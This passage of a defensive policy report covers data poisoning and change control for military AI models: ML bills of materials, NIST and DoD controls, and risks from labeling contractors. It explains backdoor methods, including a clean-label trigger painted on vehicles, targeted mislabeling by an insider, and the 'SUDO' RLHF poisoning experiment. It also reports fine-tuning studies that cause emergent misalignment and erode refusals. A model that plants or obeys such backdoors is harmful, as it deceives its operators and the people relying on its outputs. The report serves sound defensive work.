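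Some of these elements are loosely defined. A model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from, is recorded in a general description rather than its own field, which could make it harder to search. The suggested performance indicators include uptime and response time but not accuracy. The elements are voluntary, and the group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself to secure a supply chain.

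### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used formats for these records, CycloneDX and SPDX. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which covers machine-learning models, became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* shows how the format describes a model. Four parts matter most for poisoning:

- `ancestors` names the base model and its version, and can link to the base model's own bill of materials.
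- `datasets` points to a separate entry for each dataset, so several models can refer to the same one.
- `quantitativeAnalysis` holds test results, the group of inputs tested and the margin of error.
- A link of type `formulation` leads to a separate file on how the developer made the component, which is a natural place for the training steps.

The CycloneDX documentation includes a complete record for a fictional text-to-speech model. Its dataset entry gives a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", but no hash. If someone replaced the data at that address, the record would stay the same. CycloneDX has a field for hashes, so an agency can require them.

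SPDX groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's architecture, training data, training methods and test results, while the dataset profile covers sources, collection, processing and restrictions on use. A third profile, for software builds, has fields for the build's start and end times, its settings and a hash of its configuration file. A developer could describe a training run in much the same way.

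Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX requires a developer to disclose much about training. The CycloneDX schema, as quoted in erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, recommends a model card but does not require one. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* deal only with licenses. Each model or dataset needs one "declared" license, which its publisher states, and one "concluded" license, which the record's author determines. A similar pair of fields for the data's origin would help an assessor distinguish a supplier's claim from one that someone else has checked.

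### A worked example

Suppose the air force unit buys a classifier that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs. The seller fine-tuned an open-weight vision model on 40,000 pictures that a contractor labeled. The seller delivers the weights, the pictures and a CycloneDX file. The table shows what the unit's software could check and what the unit would have to take on trust.

| Entry | What a machine can check | What rests on someone's word |
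|---|---|---|
| Hash of the classifier's weights | Whether the delivered file matches | Nothing more |
| Software libraries | Whether a scan of the product finds the same ones | Little |
| Base model and version | Whether its published weights resemble the classifier's | That the seller started from that exact version |
| Base model's training data | Usually nothing | The original developer's account, if there is one |
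| Hash and number of the pictures | Whether the delivered copy matches | That the seller trained on this copy and nothing else |
| Source of the pictures | Whether any embedded dates and locations fit | Who took them and how the seller got them |
| Labeling | Whether every picture has a permitted label | Who applied the labels, and how carefully |
| Training steps and settings | Little, without a signed attestation | That the seller followed them |
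| Licenses | Whether they match what the publishers posted | That the publishers had the right to grant them |
| Accuracy on a test set | Whether a repeat of the test gives the same result | That the seller kept the test pictures out of training |

Most of the entries a machine can check describe files the unit already has. The other entries mainly concern past events that the unit did not witness. If the seller did not hand over the pictures, the unit couldn't check their hash or count either.

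CISA notes that a signature on an SBOM does not prove that its contents are accurate and complete. A recipient of ordinary software can use analysis tools to look for unlisted components in the finished program, but cannot check a model's weights for unlisted training pictures in the same way.

Generating the record automatically does not solve this problem. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a product that collects whatever metadata the model's source provides and lets users fill in or change some fields. If the publisher named the wrong dataset, the product would copy the error into a correctly formatted file.

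An ML-BOM, like a signed training record, can be accurate and complete even when the model it describes is poisoned. But it would identify the contractor and the dataset, which would help the unit find other affected systems once someone discovered the poisoning.

### How the entries fit the controls

An owner applying CM-8, the inventory control, should give the classifier its own entry. CM-8 leaves the organization to specify what information to record about each component. For models, the owner could specify the hash, the base model, the training dataset identifiers and the location of the ML-BOM.

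That blank matters because the control covers what the system contains. The 40,000 pictures and the original base model determined how the classifier behaves, but they may never be on the server that runs it. An owner could therefore leave both out and still have an accurate inventory of the deployed system. Recording them as information about the classifier avoids an argument over whether they are components.

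The moderate and high baselines add CM-8(1), which requires owners to update the inventory whenever they install, remove or update a component. They also add CM-8(3), which calls for automated detection of unauthorized hardware, software and firmware. A scan for unlisted model files would be a sensible use of CM-8(3), but the security plan should state that weights count as software. For a hosted model, the unit can record only the name and version the provider reports and the dates the unit used that version.

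SR-4, which the owner has to add to the baseline, covers the history that CM-8 can miss, including where the pictures came from. An ML-BOM could form the core of the provenance records, though the unit would also need to document any changes it made after delivery.

SA-4, the control on acquisition contracts, is in every baseline and requires the organization to write its security requirements, the documentation it expects and its acceptance criteria into the contract. Much of the information an ML-BOM should contain is available only from the seller and its contractor, so the unit needs to ask for it before signing. DoD recommends putting cybersecurity standards in contract language and applying its acquisition and supply-chain controls to data and its source. The classifier contract could require dataset hashes, the name of the labeling company, a new ML-BOM with each release, and a reason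 for every blank field.

### What federal policy requires

DoD's July 2025 guide says that the evidence for a model should include an SBOM consistent with M-22-18, a 2022 memorandum on software supply chains from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's director rescinded that memorandum and a companion policy, M-23-16, on January 23, 2026, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026).

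The replacement, M-26-05, leaves most choices to agencies. They must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies suited to their risks and missions. They may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. They may keep using the form developed under the old memorandum, on which software producers attest to secure development practices. M-26-05 does not mention AI models or datasets.

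DoD's request for an SBOM was guidance to begin with, so an authorizing official can still require one. But an owner shouldn't cite M-22-18 as the reason in a new contract. Asking for an ML-BOM by name would also be safer, since an SBOM that meets CISA's minimum might not cover the weights or the training data.

A provision of the annual defense act enacted in December 2025 directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a cybersecurity framework for the department's AI, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The summary does not mention bills of materials.

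*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), a change to a House defense bill proposed the following June, would go much further. It would bar the Defense Department from awarding, renewing or extending a contract that involves AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The amendment lists twelve items for each dataset, including its supplier, creator, country of origin and processing history. For the classifier, those items would cover most of what the unit needs to know about the pictures, but the seller would still supply the information.

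### How complete are the records?

Hugging Face doesn't require developers to disclose training data, and only 7.1% of the models in the count described earlier listed their training datasets. If an agency learned that a particular dataset was poisoned, it could search that field for about 136,000 models, but the field would be empty for about 1.78 million others.

The figure for base models, 29.6%, is harder to interpret because a blank field can mean either that the developer trained the model from scratch or that they started from an existing model and didn't declare it. CISA's rule that authors mark information as unknown or withheld would remove some of this ambiguity, particularly if they also had to write "none" when there was no base model.

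These numbers cover a whole public site, including experiments that no agency would deploy, so models from established suppliers may be better documented. But the count shows only whether a field is filled in, and developers can fill it in incorrectly. A company that built its product on a model the government bars might have a motive to do so.

### Is a partial inventory worth having?

Vought argued that M-22-18 imposed burdensome accounting and "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The same could happen with ML-BOMs. A supplier could submit a long file with the important fields blank, and an assessor could record that the supplier had provided it.

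The objection is stronger for datasets than for software. An SBOM is useful partly because public databases list vulnerable versions of software libraries, and a program can automatically check the SBOM against them. No database on that scale exists for poisoned datasets. Until one does, a list of datasets will mostly be useful when a supplier or researcher reports a particular problem.

A partial list can still save a lot of work on that day. If the classifier's record names the affected dataset, the unit knows immediately that it has to act. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough for recipients to rule out a vulnerability when the affected component is not listed. Few ML-BOMs are likely to meet that standard for training data, so when a dataset is not listed, agencies should treat its use in training as unknown and not conclude that the model is safe.

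The effort a record takes also depends on when the developer writes it. A developer can easily save a dataset's hash and source during training but may be unable to recover them two years later. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a July 2026 NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), recommends documenting models and datasets continuously. It also acknowledges that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release.

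### Training data as a trade secret

Developers object for a different reason, saying that details of their training data are valuable to competitors. The Army had planned to require contractors to submit an AI bill of materials outlining their training data, but it dropped the plan in 2024 after companies raised this objection. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said the service would instead ask for a "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with a few statistics about the algorithm. Army officials remained worried about poisoned data, but a short card would probably omit the details needed to trace it.

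The commercial concern is reasonable, because a developer may have spent heavily on finding good sources and working out how to combine them, and a detailed manifest could give a rival much of the benefit. Amironesei and Dunietz count protecting proprietary information among the outcomes that documentation affects, and discuss the tension between informing readers and being careful about what to disclose.

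Their draft deals with public documents, but a federal buyer can ask for a confidential one. Bynum's amendment, for example, would have contractors submit the record to the department. It would also require guidance on storing the records securely, with strict access controls. CoSAI also raises the possibility of having third parties audit the records of training data. An auditor could confirm that the records exist and match the stored data without passing the details to the customer.

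A developer could also disclose a dataset's hash without disclosing its contents. If investigators later obtained a suspect dataset, they could compare hashes, but only an exact copy would match. The hash would not keep the use of a public dataset secret, because anyone can download the same file and hash it.

All of these arrangements work only if the developer wants the government's business. The classifier's seller might agree to them, but it got the base model from a public website and may have no contract with that model's developer. If the developer never disclosed its training data, the seller can only mark the field as unknown. The unit can then choose a classifier built on a better-documented model or ask the authorizing official to accept the gap as part of the residual risk.

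## When does a retrained model need a new security review?

A bill of materials describes one version of a model. If the air force unit trains its vehicle classifier further on new photographs, the weights change and the old bill of materials no longer describes the model. The unit then has to decide whether the earlier security review still applies.

A model's hash doesn't help determine whether retraining calls for a new security review, because the hash changes completely whether one of a billion weights has changed or all of them have. Comparing the old and new weights shows which ones changed, but seldom how the model will behave differently.

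### Change control for weights, data and prompts

CM-2 requires a record of the system's approved configuration. The owner of a model that keeps changing could record the hash of the current weights, which is precise but goes out of date with every training run. The owner could instead record the pipeline, meaning the training code, settings, data sources and tests, and treat each set of weights as its product. It makes sense to do both, using the pipeline as the baseline and logging the hash of each set of weights it produces. NIST's draft text for CM-2 supports this reading because it includes "dynamic models" as well as pipeline configurations.

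Many language-model systems use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Prompts need a separate entry because editing the system prompt can change every answer without changing the hash of the weights. NIST's draft doesn't mention prompts because it covers models that predict or classify.

CM-3 requires people to review and approve changes, but the organization decides which types of change need approval. If it lists software updates but forgets retraining, it could replace the model's weights every week without anyone's approval.

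CM-4 requires an analysis of each change before it takes effect. According to NIST's draft, "Minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", with bias, drift and lower accuracy as possible results. Engineers can analyze much of a software change by reading it, but to analyze new weights they have to test the model after training it. CM-4(1), which is only in the high baseline, calls for analyzing changes in a separate test environment.

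CM-5 restricts who can make changes. Anyone who can add a training photograph or correct a label can change the weights indirectly, even without permission to open the model file. The restrictions should therefore cover the data store and the labeling tool too. For the development phase, DoD also suggests CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize a change.

NIST lists CM-3, CM-4(1) and CM-5 as candidates for its overlay but has drafted no guidance on them. Its draft guidance for RA-5 suggests new vulnerability scans after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline but doesn't define "significant".

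### Narrow training with broad effects

The size of a training job is a poor guide to how significant the change to the model is. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on bad examples of one task makes it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming.

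The 2025 study reproduced this result and found a stronger effect with incorrect advice. Some of the advice was absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some was subtly wrong. The subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment, and they are the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss in a quick look through the training data.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. It scored answers from 0 to 9 and counted those below 3 as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with more than 40% after fine-tuning on any of the three datasets.

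Other experiments have found much lower rates. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights and found that 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues had reported 4.7% for the same model. The 40% and 6.6% figures are not directly comparable because the scoring methods differ. The Qwen study's main experiments pair each harmful dataset with a harmless one on the same subject, such as bad and good medical advice, which helps separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning.

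Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites studies from 2024 in which the rate of unsafe answers rose sharply, sometimes peaking after only 100 harmless examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals fell substantially in two models fine-tuned on math problems, though less than with harmful data. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved many more of them.

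Of these experiments, the one closest to military imagery tested models that answer questions about pictures. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a narrowly fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the photograph. Further training on harmless data only partly corrected the problem, lowering the answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55.

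The unit's classifier only names vehicles, so it has no refusals that retraining could remove. But retraining can still cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples worsens performance on old ones. If this month's photographs all show desert, the classifier may get worse at recognizing vehicles in a forest. The tests after retraining therefore have to cover much more than the new data.

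Choosing those tests is hard because the damage is uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment varied from question to question. None of the training schedules tested clearly reduced the damage elsewhere without making the model worse at the narrow task. However, a language model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict its scores on particular questions afterward. Developers might eventually use such predictions to decide where to test.

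### Where should the threshold be?

The simplest rule is to repeat the full review after every change, so that nobody has to judge which changes are significant and the official always has current evidence. But if a review takes longer than a week, reviews of a model retrained weekly would never catch up. CSET's *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, calls the ATO process a major barrier to getting secure software to the military. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed civilians had died because fixes for known problems were waiting for approval. Delaying a classifier's update can also be dangerous if the enemy has started using a vehicle the classifier doesn't recognize.

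A second option is to repeat the review only when measured behavior crosses a limit. This spares the unit from reviewing changes that make no practical difference, but whether a review happens depends on which behavior is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models on how often they complied with risky requests and how often their answers were harmful. Compliance was generally more common than harmful answers, because a model can comply with a risky request and still give a safe answer. A limit on compliance could therefore trigger a review that a limit on harmful answers would not.

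The number of tests also matters. The Qwen replication used 400 responses, and the 95% confidence interval for its 6.6% rate ran from 4.3% to 10.1%. If an agency had set its limit at 5%, that test could not have shown whether the model exceeded it. A model with an acceptable average rate can also fail seriously on one type of input.

A behavioral limit is weakest against poisoning because a backdoor can be added without lowering test scores. Retraining that adds a backdoor might therefore not trigger a review, even though it needs one most.

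The third option is to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices, under authority that Congress granted in 2022. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes it intends to make
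- a protocol for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

An authorizing official could approve a similar plan for the classifier. The plan might allow weekly retraining on photographs from the current cameras, with the current vehicle classes and labeling team. A new camera, vehicle class or source of labels would require another review. CM-3 allows for such a plan, and DoD's guide calls it "key" to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into operation.

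The FDA's approach needs adjusting for military use because medical-device plans deal mainly with honest mistakes and changing patient data, while a military plan has to assume that an adversary may learn the rules and design poisoned data to satisfy them. Limits on data sources therefore matter as much as limits on performance. The best arrangement for a frequently retrained model is probably an approved plan that includes behavioral limits, plus a full review at fixed intervals. The full review could coincide with DoD's annual control review.

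### Continuous authorization

Under a continuous ATO, the authorizing official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors software. The team can then release new versions without a separate decision on each one, as long as it keeps producing satisfactory evidence.

Defense policy increasingly favors this approach. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page reproduces a rule that programs should design automated testing and monitoring to support continuous or accelerated authorization wherever practicable. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that in September 2025 the Defense Department (DoD) announced a new risk management construct to replace its existing framework. DoD's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, lists continuous monitoring and authorization among the construct's tenets.

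A model trained on poisoned photographs could pass all the automated checks in a software pipeline, which mostly test for vulnerable libraries, coding errors and bad settings. Continuous authorization may therefore suit weekly retraining less well than it appears to. In July 2025 DoD said it still had to define the criteria for AI systems to receive continuous authorization. It also left the department's AI office and system owners to set standards for how often to monitor performance and how far performance may fall.

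The newest policy, the Department of War's (DoW's) *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), does not fill that gap. (Department of War is the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department, as Harper (2026) explains in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.) The instruction took effect on September 8. Unlike the largely advisory 2025 guide, it sets policy, and components must request an exception to depart from it.

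For each "AI-enabled capability", components must define performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. This gives the classifier's owner a firm basis for testing, but the instruction doesn't specify what should happen when a model falls below a benchmark, and it doesn't mention retraining or weights. Its definition of software covers programs and the "related material" needed to produce them, so an owner and an assessor could disagree about whether new weights are a software change.

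Another provision requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clearly covers an AI programming assistant. A target classifier doesn't generate software, so its owner could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable. The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. That rule appears in a passage about code, so applying it to retrained weights would stretch its meaning.

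### A classifier retrained every week

Suppose the unit's drones send back 5,000 photographs a week. Contractors label the vehicles in them, and engineers retrain the classifier every Friday under a change plan that the authorizing official has approved. The table shows reasonable checks at each step and how poisoned data could pass them.

| Step | Check | Controls | How poison could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
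| Collect photographs | Confirm which drone took each one, and that nobody altered it | SI-7, SI-10(5) | The photograph is genuine, but the enemy arranged the scene |
| Label vehicles | Have a second person label a sample | CM-5, SR-4 | The labels are correct, or the wrong ones fall outside the sample |
| Assemble the dataset | Compare totals by place, source and vehicle; record the hash | CM-2, SI-7 | A few pictures barely change the totals |
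| Train | Confirm the approved code and settings | CM-3, CM-5 | The training program works properly and learns the false pattern |
| Test | Run a fixed, private test set in a separate environment | CM-4, CM-4(1) | No test picture contains the trigger |
| Release | Have two people approve the new weights and record their hash | CM-3, CM-5(4) | The approvers see only good results |
| Operate | Investigate unusual outputs and operators' reports | SI-4 | The enemy saves the trigger for an important moment |

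The enemy could probably attack the first step most easily, because that requires no access to any computer. It could paint yellow squares on civilian trucks in places the drones often photograph. Contractors would correctly label them "civilian truck", and the classifier might gradually associate the square with that label. The enemy could then paint squares on its armored vehicles. This clean-label backdoor might well fail. The classifier can already recognize trucks by their shape, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the square than if the labels were wrong.

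The attack becomes easier if the unit saves money by using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Once a square causes a wrong prediction, that prediction becomes a training label, and the next retraining reinforces the error.

The attacker also benefits over time because poisoned photographs accumulate. Ten a week are only 0.2% of the new data. If the unit keeps everything, it will have 260 of them after six months, still 0.2% of the total. Experiments on language models by Souly and colleagues suggest that the count may matter more than the share, although nobody has established a dangerous number for a classifier like this one. Keeping only the latest four weeks of field data would cap the count at 40 but make forgetting more likely.

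Discarding old photographs doesn't help much if each Friday's training starts from the previous Friday's weights, because those weights may retain the effects of the poisoned ones. The unit can avoid this by starting each time from the weights the official originally reviewed, but that takes more computing, and the unit has to decide which field data to include again.

For a similar reason, the unit should use the test step to compare each new model with the one the official authorized as well as with last week's. If the plan allows accuracy to fall by up to 0.4 percentage points each week, the classifier could lose more than ten points in six months without exceeding the weekly limit.

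The unit should investigate an unexplained drop in performance before training the model again. In its draft text for SC-5(3), a control on denial-of-service attacks, NIST treats activity outside performance thresholds as a possible sign of attack that should lead to notifications and incident response. For the classifier, that would mean pausing the weekly training and examining the new photographs. Meanwhile, the unit can return to an earlier model if it has kept one, as CM-2(3) requires.

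### Models that the vendor updates

The unit could instead send its photographs to a hosted model. The vendor can then retrain the model at any time. The unit may receive no change request to review, and the model's name may stay the same.

Some vendors let customers choose a fixed model version, and the unit should do so when it can. However, vendors eventually retire old versions, and they can change the filters, system prompts or software around a model without changing its weights. The unit also has to trust the vendor's claim that the version is fixed.

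The contract can require notice before any update, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and a description of what changed. SR-8, the control on notification agreements, is a reasonable place to put these terms, but the owner should name model updates explicitly. Otherwise, a supplier could assume it has to report only security compromises.

Current defense policy doesn't supply contract language requiring vendors to tell customers when a model changes. DoW requires vendors to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities, but an ordinary model update is neither. Its suggested terms for online software subscriptions cover incident reporting, continuous monitoring and help with leaving the service, but not notice of model changes. Vendors of AI programming tools must guarantee that they won't use government data to train outside models, but that guarantee doesn't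 require them to disclose model changes.

NIST's draft overlay covers hosted models in both use cases. It assumes that the same quality metrics apply whether an agency or a vendor trains the model, and its text for SA-15(1) mentions periodic reviews against those metrics. For a hosted classifier, the unit could run a private set of photographs through the service on a schedule and compare the answers with earlier ones. Some answers may vary even when the vendor has changed nothing, so the unit needs to measure normal variation first.

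How often the unit runs the test determines how long a change can go unnoticed. If it tests every Monday morning, an update the vendor makes that afternoon could affect almost a week of target identifications before anyone sees a difference.

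## How far do supply-chain controls reach the people who label training data?

The air force unit's vehicle classifier learns from labels that people apply, often under contract, whether the unit retrains the model itself or buys updates from a vendor. NIST wrote the supply-chain controls mainly for dealings with companies, but an individual worker can poison a label, and that worker may work for a subcontractor the unit has never heard of.

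### How the military buys labels

To label an aerial photograph, a worker marks each object and assigns it a class, such as a type of aircraft. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military and intelligence agencies, buys this work through a contract called Sequoia. NGA capped the contract at $708 million over up to seven years and planned to choose a single company (NGA, 2024). Many of the labels will train models for Maven, the military program that uses AI to find and track objects in surveillance imagery. NGA officials call Sequoia the largest US government data-labeling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

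Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, won the contract in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) lists BAE Systems' US subsidiary, the satellite company Vantor, and Whiteboard Federal as partners. The company's press release adds "and others". NGA posted the full request for proposals only on a classified site, so the public can't see what vetting it requires of labelers.

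Scale AI, a larger company that had worked on Maven for four years, lost the competition but has a separate agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement began in September 2025 with a $100 million ceiling and a first project, worth $40.7 million, to supply AI-ready data (Axios, *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*, 2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million. Any part of the department can start a project under the agreement without a new competition, according to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, which Harris (2026) wrote for the company. Scale's center in St. Louis trains its annotators to label infrared images, radar images and ordinary photographs.

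Enabled Intelligence labels data in-house and sends none of that work abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Candidates typically take an online labeling test and attend a boot camp. ClearanceJobs (2024) describes a 2024 training program whose graduates could go on to obtain a clearance for top secret and compartmented intelligence.

Commercial labeling companies often distribute small tasks online to gig workers, many of them overseas. A military unit can depend on those workers without hiring any, because a commercial language model it licenses may have been trained on their ratings.

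The workforce can also change after an award. In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence added the AI company Seekr as a subcontractor across its national security work. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Seekr will build AI agents to speed up labeling and quality checks while keeping to a 95% accuracy standard.

### Security lapses at labeling companies

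In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some of the files were also editable. Editable labeling instructions would be especially dangerous, because a changed definition could mislead every honest worker on the project.

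Quality control has failed too. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, reports that contributors to a Scale AI program submitted large amounts of gibberish, wrong information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. The program was meant to have experts train Google's models.

Mercor recruits specialists to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the breach to malicious code that hackers planted in LiteLLM, an open-source library, to steal login credentials. An extortion group later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

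These incidents involved leaks and poor work on commercial projects, but the same weaknesses would help an attacker poison a dataset. Anyone with a labeler's stolen password could submit false labels under the name of someone who had passed every background check.

Leaked personnel files could also help an attacker find someone to coerce. Lawsuits filed against Mercor in April allege that it shared applicants' background checks with partners and monitored contractors' computers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Any labeling company that screens its staff holds similar records, so it has to protect them as carefully as the images.

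### What a malicious or coerced labeler can do

Random labeling errors would show up in ordinary accuracy tests, so a malicious labeler would do better to mislabel one class under one condition. For example, the labeler could mark armored vehicles correctly except under a certain pattern of camouflage netting, where they would be labeled "civilian truck". The enemy could then use that netting to make a model trained on those labels mistake its armored vehicles for civilian trucks.

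Unlike an attacker who can edit the images, a labeler has to work with what is already in them. If few of the photographs show the netting, the labeler can't add more, though an accomplice who supplies photographs could.

Labelers of language-model data can influence a model in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

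In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator in this process. They took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts, and reversed the choices for those prompts so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They wanted to produce a model that would behave safely until a user typed "SUDO", then comply with any harmful request.

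The reward model was easy to poison. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut its accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44%, worse than guessing, when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on clean prompts did not fall.

The final language model was more resistant. The backdoor worked across subjects only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights were about equally vulnerable. With 3% poisoned, the attack succeeded if the team ran the last stage of training twice or limited the poison to one subject, murder. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% would probably be impractical for a real attacker.

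That judgment depends on the size of the workforce. One person among thousands of gig workers could not supply 5% of the data, but one of twenty specialists might. That specialist would have to poison almost every comparison they ranked, though, which a reviewer could easily notice. The experiment had no reviewer, and it let the same person write the prompt and rank the answers. A separate ranker would probably choose the safe answer despite the strange word at the end of the prompt.

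Later work has focused on attackers who can change only the choices. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculates the fewest changes needed to steer a reward model toward a chosen target. Given a planned attack, the method can also search for one that needs fewer changes to produce the same reward model. The paper cites earlier experiments in which existing defenses gave limited protection.

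*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified mathematical version, reversing one choice shifts the training signal by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so an attacker could work out much of a reversal's effect in advance. This would be more useful to an insider who holds the whole dataset than to a labeler who sees one batch at a time. The 5% figure came from a process with two training stages, so it may not hold for direct preference optimization.

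### Which controls reach the labeler?

The table applies the most relevant controls to the unit's labeling contract. The last column shows where each control appears in DoD's tables and whether DoD lists it for models, infrastructure or both.

| Control | What the unit could require | DoD's placement |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3 Supply chain controls and processes | A process for finding weak points between the photograph and the finished label | Design (models) |
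| SR-5 Acquisition strategies, tools and methods | Buying methods that reduce risk, such as hiding a dataset's purpose from labelers | None |
| SR-6 Supplier assessments and reviews | Regular reviews of the labeling company and its subcontractors | Design (both) |
| SA-4 Acquisition process | Contract terms on screening, records and acceptance tests | Design, development (both) |
| SA-9 External system services | Security rules for the company's labeling platform, with monitoring | Development (models) |
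| PS-3 Personnel screening | Background checks before a person gets access | Development (models) |
| PS-7 External personnel security | Screening rules for contractors' staff, and notice when people with access leave | None |
| AC-6 Least privilege | Access only to assigned pictures, with no power to change other people's labels | Development, deployment (both) |
| AU-6, AU-10 Audit review; non-repudiation | Records that tie each label to one person, and regular review of them | Development (both) |

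PS-7 covers a contractor's employees more directly than any other control, so its absence from DoD's tables is surprising. The practical effect should be small because PS-7 and SR-5 are both in all three NIST baselines, but an owner who worked only from the tables could still miss them.

DoD lists altered labels as a threat, but it describes an attacker who first "gains access to training environment". A labeler already has access, and changing labels is part of the job. Access restrictions keep outsiders out and limit how many images one worker can handle, but they can't be used to tell a false label from an honest one.

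PS-3 requires screening before a person gets access to the system, but a contractor's worker may label pictures on the company's platform and never log in to a federal one. The unit therefore has to rely mostly on the contract to cover these workers. DoD says that its organizations must hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization using the AI system, and the unit can write that requirement into the contract under SA-4.

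SR-3(3) requires prime contractors to pass their security terms on to subcontractors, but no NIST baseline includes it and DoD's tables omit it. DoD lists SR-6, which covers supplier reviews, only at the design stage, although its guide recommends repeated reviews when suppliers release updates. Seekr joined Enabled Intelligence's programs eleven months after NGA awarded the Sequoia contract, so a single review before the award would not have covered Seekr. The contract should require the government's approval before a new company or a new AI tool starts applying labels.

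These terms apply to the gig workers who label data for a commercial language model only if the model's developer agrees to them, so the unit should at least ask how the developer screens and checks those workers.

Audit records are most useful after something goes wrong. If investigators suspect one labeler, they can find all of that person's work and have someone else redo it. Many datasets contain only the final label for each picture, so the unit should ask for every individual answer, the time it was given and a code identifying the labeler.

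### The arithmetic of redundant labeling

A common safeguard is to have several people label each picture and accept the majority's answer. Suppose there are two possible labels and three people, who each make mistakes independently 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The unit can get the same 2.8% error rate with fewer labels by asking two people about each picture and bringing in a third only when they disagree, which happens 18% of the time. For 40,000 pictures, that takes about 87,200 labels, compared with 120,000 if three people label every picture.

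The calculation assumes honest mistakes. The next table shows how often the majority is wrong on a targeted picture if the malicious labelers all give the same wrong answer and the honest ones still err 10% of the time.

| People per picture | None malicious | One malicious | Two malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.8% | 19% | 100% |
| Five | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% |

When three people vote on each label, a single malicious labeler loses most votes, and each loss leaves a record of disagreement. If two malicious labelers cooperate, they always win, and the honest labeler appears to be the one making mistakes.

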